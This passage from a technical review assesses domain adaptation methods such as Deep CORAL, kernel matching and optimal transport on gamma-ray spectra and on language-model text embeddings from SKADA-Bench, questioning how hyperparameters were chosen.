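On real spectra, Deep CORAL removed about two fifths of the errors, and its gain was statistically significant for all five network designs on both detectors. Methods that match more than covariances did better on average, the Gaussian kernel by 2 points and the adversarial network by 3 to 5. But the ranking of the methods depended on the network design. With a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the spectrum, Deep CORAL was the best of the seven methods on both detectors, at 93.7% and 89.5%, and beat the Gaussian kernel by 6 to 10 points. With a fully connected network, Deep CORAL gained only 5 points, while the Gaussian kernel gained 10 to 15. The researchers suggest that covariances capture the strongly correlated features that convolutional networks produce, which is plausible, but one convolutional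 network is not enough to test it.

On the second simulator, Deep CORAL was significantly better than the baseline on only two of the five designs and worse on the other three. The researchers think that the spectra of each isotope may differ more between the two simulators, or that estimating mixtures is simply harder. Their measurements are evidence against the first explanation. The ratio of the distance between spectra of the same isotope across domains to the distance within each domain was about 1.4 for the two simulators and 1.9 for simulated and real spectra, so the shift within each isotope was smaller where adaptation helped least. But they could calculate the first ratio only for single isotopes, not for the mixtures in the test.

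As with subspace alignment, how similar the domains looked was a poor predictor of accuracy. Adversarial training visibly merged the two simulators on two-dimensional maps of the network's features, but the mixture score rose by only 0.04. The maps for the real spectra looked much the same before and after adaptation, yet accuracy rose by 14 points.

The researchers could trace the improvement on some spectra to a physical cause. The lanthanum bromide detector itself gives off X-rays at 32 kiloelectronvolts (keV). The source-only network confused this peak with the 40 keV X-rays of europium-152 and identified only 17% of the potassium-40 spectra correctly. After matching with the Gaussian kernel, the network relied on potassium-40's line at 1,460 keV and identified 83%. The unlabelled spectra all contain the detector's peak, whatever the isotope, so matching the domains tends to make the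 network ignore it.

This is a favourable case for matching. A network trained on target labels makes no errors on the real spectra, so the classes are perfectly separable in the target and the only problem is finding the right boundaries. The researchers call for tests on mixed sources and weaker signals.

It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on target labels. The researchers ran 100 trials to choose the settings for each method and design. They hid the labels of the target training spectra but not those of the validation spectra, and they don't say which score they used to pick the best trial. The choice was important for Deep CORAL, whose selected penalty weights ranged from 11 to 1.2 billion. Some of that range comes from the formula. The fully connected network has 4,096 outputs at the matched layer, so the factor 1/(4d²) divides its loss by 67 million. But the convolutional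 network's weight was 1,273 for one detector and 11 for the other, with the same design and isotopes. Such values would be hard to guess in advance. If target labels did guide the search, the gain of 10 points would be smaller in practice, though probably not zero. In SKADA-Bench, choosing settings with target labels added at most 5 points for Deep CORAL, and nothing on two of the four datasets.

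### Features from pretrained language models

SKADA-Bench also includes a small test of these corrections on features from large pretrained models. For its newsgroup posts and Amazon reviews, Lalou and colleagues used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then kept the 50 strongest components.

The shift was large on the newsgroup posts, where the source-only classifier scored 59% and a classifier trained on target labels scored 100%. CORAL raised accuracy to 73%, so more than a quarter of the answers were still wrong after it matched the covariances. A version of optimal transport designed to keep each source class together as it moves the data reached 97% without target labels. It uses the source labels, which are available in any unsupervised adaptation problem but which CORAL does not use when it matches the covariances. However, this version of optimal transport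 fell below the source-only baseline on Office-Home, so it is not a general replacement for CORAL.

On the reviews, the language model's features left little to correct. The source-only classifier scored 70%, and the one trained on target labels scored 73%. CORAL did not change the score, while subspace alignment lost 3 points and the class-preserving optimal transport lost 2.

Two datasets are too few to tell which outcome is typical. The features also come from models that turn a whole text into a single vector, so the results may not apply to the internal activations of large language models, which have thousands of dimensions and differ from word to word.
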